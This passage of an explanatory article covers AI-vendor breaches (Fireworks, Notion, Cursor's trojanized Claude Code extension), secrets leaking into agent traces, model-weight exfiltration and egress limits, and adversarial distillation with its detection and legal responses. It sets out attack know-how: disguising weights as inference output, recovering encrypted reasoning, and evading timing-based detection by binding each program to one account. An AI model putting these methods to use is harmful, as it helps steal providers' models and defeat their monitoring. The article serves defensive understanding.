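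Notion used Fireworks to serve open models inside its product and to run classification jobs for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use Notion's AI assistant. The intruders took transcripts of chats used in Insights.

*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most carried no author's name or workspace and could not be attributed. They left out the results of any tools the assistant had used but included whatever people had typed. On 11 November Notion cancelled keys to its own service that it had found in the affected messages.

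A transcript with no name attached can still identify someone. If an employee of the insurer had asked the assistant to summarise a claimant's letter, the transcript would include the claimant's name and illness.

Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain Notion's data, and that Notion's notice does not explain why the transcripts were stored. Fireworks says its inference service keeps no data by default and was not affected. Both statements could be accurate if the classification jobs used saved files of old chats, since a promise about live requests would not necessarily cover those files. This is a guess, but customers could usefully ask whether "no retention" applies to every service they use or just to one.

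Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted all its data there. Deleting a record does not cancel any keys it contains, as UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* points out.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to altered software

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents that write and change programs. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, which the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarise Cursor's account of what followed:

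1. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. The key allowed reading but not writing.
2. The bucket held traces, which are step-by-step records of coding agents' sessions. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their sessions for training. Some contained working credentials.
3. With those credentials the attacker entered online services that Cursor used for its business. They took archived code, customer contact details, some support emails, and passwords or keys that users had sent to the support team.
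4. Cursor noticed the activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed. But the attacker already had another one, which could publish to Cursor's marketplace for extensions (add-ons for the editor).
5. On 29 October the attacker used it to replace stored copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's marketplace then offered the altered copies as ordinary updates.

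The altered versions were available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Cursor blocked the attacker's last known activity on 1 November.

The extension ran the attacker's code as soon as the editor loaded it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how the code added the attacker's SSH key to the user's account and opened a connection that let the attacker log in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could tell from the names which developers were worth returning to.

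The remote login probably failed on many machines. It works only if the computer's SSH service is running, and turning that on usually requires administrator rights. On Macs, a programming error often made the malware skip the step.

Help Net Security initially reported that the security firm Phorion had found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor's editor uses. Cursor later said that the attacker changed only the copies Cursor stored, and that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's original was compromised. If so, comparing each stored copy's digest with the original's would probably have exposed the change.

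The extension was software, and no model was altered. Still, the case undermines the common assumption that a thief with read-only access can learn things but not change them. The bucket contained keys, and some of them led to another key that could publish. David notes that Uber, Cursor and Notion each point to Fireworks, but that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three incidents.

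### Why records of AI use contain passwords

A record of AI use usually has to include the text of the exchange, because engineers need it to find faults or train the next model. An ordinary web server's log, by contrast, might record only that a user opened a page at 10:14.

Coding agents make this worse. A language model can act only on what is in its input, so the software running the agent adds to that input the contents of every file the agent opens and the output of every command it runs. Suppose a developer at the insurer asks an agent why the claims database won't connect. The agent opens the settings file, which contains the database password. The password, which the developer never typed, is now in the model's input, then in the saved trace, and then in a training dataset in a bucket shared with a vendor.

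LiteLLM believed the attacker had similarly taken engineers' tokens from gateway logs before the second malicious LiteLLM release. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM had seen cases in which Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into the body of a response, which a gateway that logs responses would then store.

Cursor says the exposed traces involved fewer than 0.05% of users, and the exposed credentials fewer than 0.01% of customers. These figures are less reassuring for the company than for the typical user, because one working key was enough for the attacker to gain further access.

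Companies can scan records for secrets before saving them. Many keys have a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, but a password in the middle of a sentence does not, so a scanner will miss some secrets. Short-lived credentials reduce the remaining risk because they expire, and most of Cursor's traces were months old. Deleting traces after training also helps, though a company may want to keep them to track down poisoned data, as the NSA's guidance recommends. It could keep the record of each trace's origin and delete the text.

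### Other thefts of model weights

The group that breached Fireworks was apparently looking for keys to sell, so it may have taken the model weights only incidentally. Other criminals steal models deliberately. Google's threat researchers saw several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole proprietary models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The victims included technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies. An extortionist can profit from a stolen model without knowing how to run it or finding a buyer, as long as the owner wants it kept private.

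Researchers had already shown that stored models were exposed. In 2024 Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP's AI service and reached what it described as millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code (TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024)). Wiz later searched GitHub for secrets that leading AI companies had published by mistake. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that one company's leaked tokens gave access to about a thousand private models.

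### How long it takes to copy a model

A thief who can read the weights still has to move them. Network speeds are given in bits and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte, so:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

For a model of 1.5 terabytes, about the size of 750 billion weights at two bytes each:

- At 10 gigabits per second: 12,000 billion bits ÷ 10 billion = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes
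- At 100 megabits per second: 12,000 billion bits ÷ 100 million = 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours

The first speed is ordinary for a server in a data centre, and the theft could be over before an engineer answered an alert. At the second speed, the defenders would have more than a day to notice and cut the connection.

Many companies own only an adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights trained to fine-tune an open model without changing its original weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights, while two thin matrices of 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192 have 262,144 in total, or 256 times fewer. An adapter for the whole model might take up 200 megabytes.

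| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large model | 1.5 terabytes | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 139 days |
| The insurer's full model | 140 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 13 days |
| Adapter | 200 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |

An adapter is useless without the model it was trained for, but if that model is open, the thief can download it for free. The stolen 200 megabytes contain everything the insurer added to the model. Limiting transfer speeds can delay the theft of a very large model for days, but it barely delays the theft of an adapter. Small files need tight permissions and encryption, with the key guarded separately.

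### Where egress limits work

A limit on outbound data is useful only if the machines holding the weights rarely need to send out large amounts. Training clusters often need to, because engineers copy checkpoints to other sites. Operators can send those copies over a separate approved route and keep the limit on all other traffic.

Kubernetes' standard network policies do not limit how fast a pod can send data. Some network plugins can limit each pod's rate, but an intruder who controlled a hundred pods could send data at a hundred times that rate. A limit on total outbound traffic therefore belongs at the edge of the network.

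Network limits also have to cover storage. In the Uber and Cursor cases, the data sat in cloud storage that a key could open, so a limit on a cluster's traffic would not have applied. The owner needs a rule on the bucket that accepts requests only from the owner's network.

Thieves can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with a modest loss of quality. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would then take about eight hours instead of 33.

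An intruder on an inference server can also disguise the weights as answers, and a limit on outgoing data that is high enough for customer traffic would let them through. Suppose a busy service sends 1,000 answers a second, each about 2 kilobytes. At that rate of 2 megabytes a second, 1.5 terabytes of weights would take just under nine days to send.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's answers on a separate trusted machine. If the checker has the random numbers the model used to pick its words, it can work out which words the real model could have produced. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the data an intruder could hide in the answers to under 0.5% of the unchecked amount, making a theft more than 200 times slower. If the same reduction held for the busy service above, a nine-day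 theft would take almost five years. The method needs a trusted checker and extra computing, and it does not stop an intruder who has another way to get the data out.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

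| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
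| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND advised developers to keep model weights on a few closely watched systems, give fewer people access to them and harden the programs that use them. It concluded that stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

The group linked to Fireworks looks like the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop. But misusing an employee's credentials can take few resources, and it might work even against a company that had spent heavily on other protections. RAND also wrote mainly for developers guarding a few very valuable models. A hosting company holds thousands of less valuable models for many owners and has to keep them ready to run, so it is harder for it to follow the advice to keep models on a few closely watched systems.

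### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research clusters that run on Kubernetes and use RBAC, admission control and a list of approved internet addresses, the same controls the insurer would use.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted more than 100 security measures to protect its most capable model at the time from sophisticated non-state attackers. A second person had to approve any access to the weights. Anthropic had also begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, and said it was using their size to the defender's advantage. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities.

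These descriptions come from the companies themselves and cover which measures exist more than how well they work. They also concern the developers' own models, whereas a company whose adapter sits with a hosting provider depends on that provider's security and on how much it has given the provider. David advises customers to restrict each key they give a vendor, send as little data as possible, and practise cutting the vendor off. The insurer could also keep its own copy of the adapter and a list of every credential the provider holds, so it could leave within hours of a warning.

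## Distillation: copying a model through its own interface

A customer without access to a model's weights can still copy part of what the model does by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from "adversarial" distillation, which the model's owner has not permitted.

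### From answers to a new model

Suppose the insurer lets independent brokers put questions to its claims model, and one broker wants a copy. The broker could proceed like this:

1. Collect several thousand questions about claims.
2. Send them to the insurer's model (the teacher) and save its answers.
3. Discard the bad answers. For mathematics or code, a program can do this by checking results.
4. Fine-tune another model (the student) on the remaining questions and answers.

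During fine-tuning, a program works through each saved answer and adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. For each token:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to about 0.1.

A distiller can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and further training makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

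The student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of questions the distiller chose. It does not receive the teacher's weights and may differ from it in size and design. A student trained on flood claims may not improve at motor claims. A student also may not refuse the dangerous requests that the teacher refuses, unless the distiller trains it to.

### Recovering exact weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers some of a model's actual weights. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. A model might have 8,192 internal numbers and 128,000 tokens, so the 128,000 scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. The researchers collected enough scores to work out, from how they varied together, the length of the internal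 list and then the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

This cost them under $20 for each of two older OpenAI models. But a matrix of the size in this example has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of a 70-billion-weight model, and the attack did not recover the other layers. It also relied on interface features that revealed information about token scores. OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the researchers warned them.

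A newer attack recovers a model's hidden reasoning instead of its weights. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers often show the user only a summary and send the full reasoning in encrypted form to the user's software, which returns it with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes research from August 2026 in which a weaker model from the same provider turned a stronger model's encrypted reasoning back into readable text. The researchers tested the attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer repeat it after the companies had acknowledged their report. This reasoning helps a distiller because it includes steps that the final answer leaves out.

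### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying skills from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
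| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to suit censors | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

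Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. In July 2026, OpenAI also found a campaign to extract hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*,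 OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, one of the three companies. OpenAI did not know whether everyone involved was working together.

### Six companies named by US agencies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

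Some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run, so using its answers would not require a fraudulent account. The lists are therefore poor evidence of what went into any particular model, although these problems do not refute the main accusation.

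*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI. Moonshot had already denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice in China. In its November 2026 report, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Reuters also noted that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. In the United States, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output, according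 to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

Sources disagree most sharply about how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of the benefit, because a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse and finding a mixture that helps is a research problem.

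### How much a student gains

Controlled experiments give a better idea of the effect, though on a much smaller scale. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports results from earlier work with a student model of 360 million weights. The student was trained on 3,000 of a teacher model's answers and then tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

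| Questions sent to the teacher | Gain on GSM8K, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Problems from a public mathematics dataset | 10.4 |
| An equal mix of those problems and ordinary users' questions | 7.6 |
| Problems that a model had rewritten to sound like users | 4.4 |
| Real users' questions, selected to favour the useful topic | 2.2 |

A few thousand answers can therefore produce a measurable improvement, but a distiller who disguises the questions gets less from each answer. The student model was tiny, so the figures do not show how much millions of answers would improve a leading model.

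In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI tested whether hidden reasoning makes better training data. It trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work, giving some copies the teacher's exact reasoning and others only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the exact reasoning usually gave better results after the first round of training. After further training, it helped only when the student could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the summaries did better with less computing. Hiding the reasoning may limit what a distiller gains, but the visible answers remain useful.

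### Why the cluster's controls let it through

The broker who copies the insurer's model has a valid account and sends well-formed questions. RBAC and network policies allow these requests because the service is meant to answer them. Admission control doesn't apply because no new workload starts. The broker never moves or alters the weights, so their signature remains valid.

Egress limits don't help either. At 2 kilobytes each, 3,000 answers total 6 megabytes, while the insurer's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Even MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total only about 26 gigabytes at that size, spread over many accounts. Checking that each answer came from the model can expose weights disguised as answers, but it wouldn't detect distillation, because the answers are genuine.

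The evidence is in the pattern of use, which the insurer can see only if its gateway records who asked what and when.

### Account checks, rate limits and traffic analysis

The US agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the warning signs include use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and groups of accounts that behave alike. An honest company running an overnight batch job could show some of these signs.

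Per-account request limits do little against a large network of accounts. Anthropic reported that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which no practical limit would block.

Providers can also look for unusual questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of recent questions with normal past traffic, so it can respond to a shift in subject even when each question looks innocent. But questions alone may identify only some of the accounts in a campaign. In Khilar's earlier work, a content test flagged 12 to 31% of these accounts, although 94 to 100% of those it flagged belonged to a campaign.

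Khilar's newer method uses timing to find the rest of a campaign's accounts. If eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, only about eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one goes idle, another soon starts. The activity of 40 unrelated people would vary much more. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the others against unrelated accounts. Within 20 minutes, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time for several common ways of sharing accounts.

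A distiller can escape by tying each copy of the program to one account. This does not reduce throughput when quotas are generous, but in Khilar's tests with tight quotas and few simultaneous requests allowed, it cut throughput to 55 to 61%. Rate limits can slow a distiller who uses this evasion even when they do not stop the copying, though tight limits also slow honest customers.

A more basic limitation is that timing can show that accounts share software, but not what the software is for. A legitimate company that spreads work over several of its own accounts therefore looks exactly like a campaign. For this reason, Khilar recommends using timing mainly to extend an investigation that began with other evidence.

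### Hiding reasoning and altering answers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new measures had cut the amount of reasoning text distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic restricted how encrypted reasoning could move between accounts and models, added filters for extraction attempts and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the system's false alarm rate at under 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a customer who sends a million requests a day could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked.

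The defences affect honest users in other ways too. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that some developers had to change their software, and that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests it blocks. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive, but innocent customers may also pay for answers they never receive. The measurements cover only Anthropic's own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold.

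OpenAI tested its protections with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. A campaign that makes thousands of attempts may still recover some reasoning at these rates, so providers also ban accounts.

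The US agencies suggest going further by giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This is the riskiest measure for honest customers. A blocked request produces an error that someone can report. But if a provider wrongly suspected the insurer, the insurer's staff would get worse answers about claims and have no reason to look for a cause.

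A provider can watermark its model's output by slightly favouring certain words in a secret statistical pattern, which a student model trained on the text may pick up. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected the pattern in a student whose weights were public, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The probability of such a result by chance was below one in 100,000. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a distiller could remove the pattern, for example by rewriting the answers before training. Even if the pattern survives, it can only provide evidence after the copying has happened.

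### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

Contracts cover distillation most directly. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that buys saved answers from a proxy may not have agreed to one. The insurer is in a better position than Anthropic because it knows its brokers by name and can probably sue them in its own country.

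Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights can qualify, and its hidden reasoning might, but answers sent to any paying customer are harder to call secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats reverse engineering as lawful but misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A provider could therefore point to the false details used to open accounts. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to copy a huge number of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. It is unclear whether courts would apply the same reasoning to a model's answers.

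Copyright probably helps least. It protects particular expression, such as text or program code, but not a skill or a method, so a student model that solves the same problems with different weights has not copied the teacher's file. US law also requires a human author, as another appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so the provider generally has no copyright in text that its model generated alone.

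Chinese developers are uncertain about the boundary too. Reuters reports that some have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins.
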